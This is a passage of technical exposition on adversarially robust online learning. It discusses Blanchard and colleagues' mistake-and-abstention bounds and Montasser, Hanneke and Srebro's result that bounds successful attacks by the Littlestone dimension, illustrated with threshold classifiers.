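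Blanchard and colleagues match this limit with a learner whose mistakes and counted abstentions are each on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, or about 3,200 in the example. They have comparable results against adaptive attackers only for some classes. For flat boundaries in $p$ dimensions, their bound includes a factor of $p^5(\log T)^5$. That factor alone is about 16 million for two dimensions and a million inputs, so the bound is useful only for much longer streams.

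If the learner can recognise successful attacks afterwards, it can learn from them instead of abstaining. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that updates its classifier after each successful attack and doesn't know in advance which changes the attacker can make. If some classifier in the class withstands all of those changes, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that a well-chosen sequence of inputs can force on any learner. For cut-offs on a line with 1,024 possible positions, the dimension is ten, because each mistake can rule out half of the remaining positions. If the cut-off can be any real number, the dimension is infinite.
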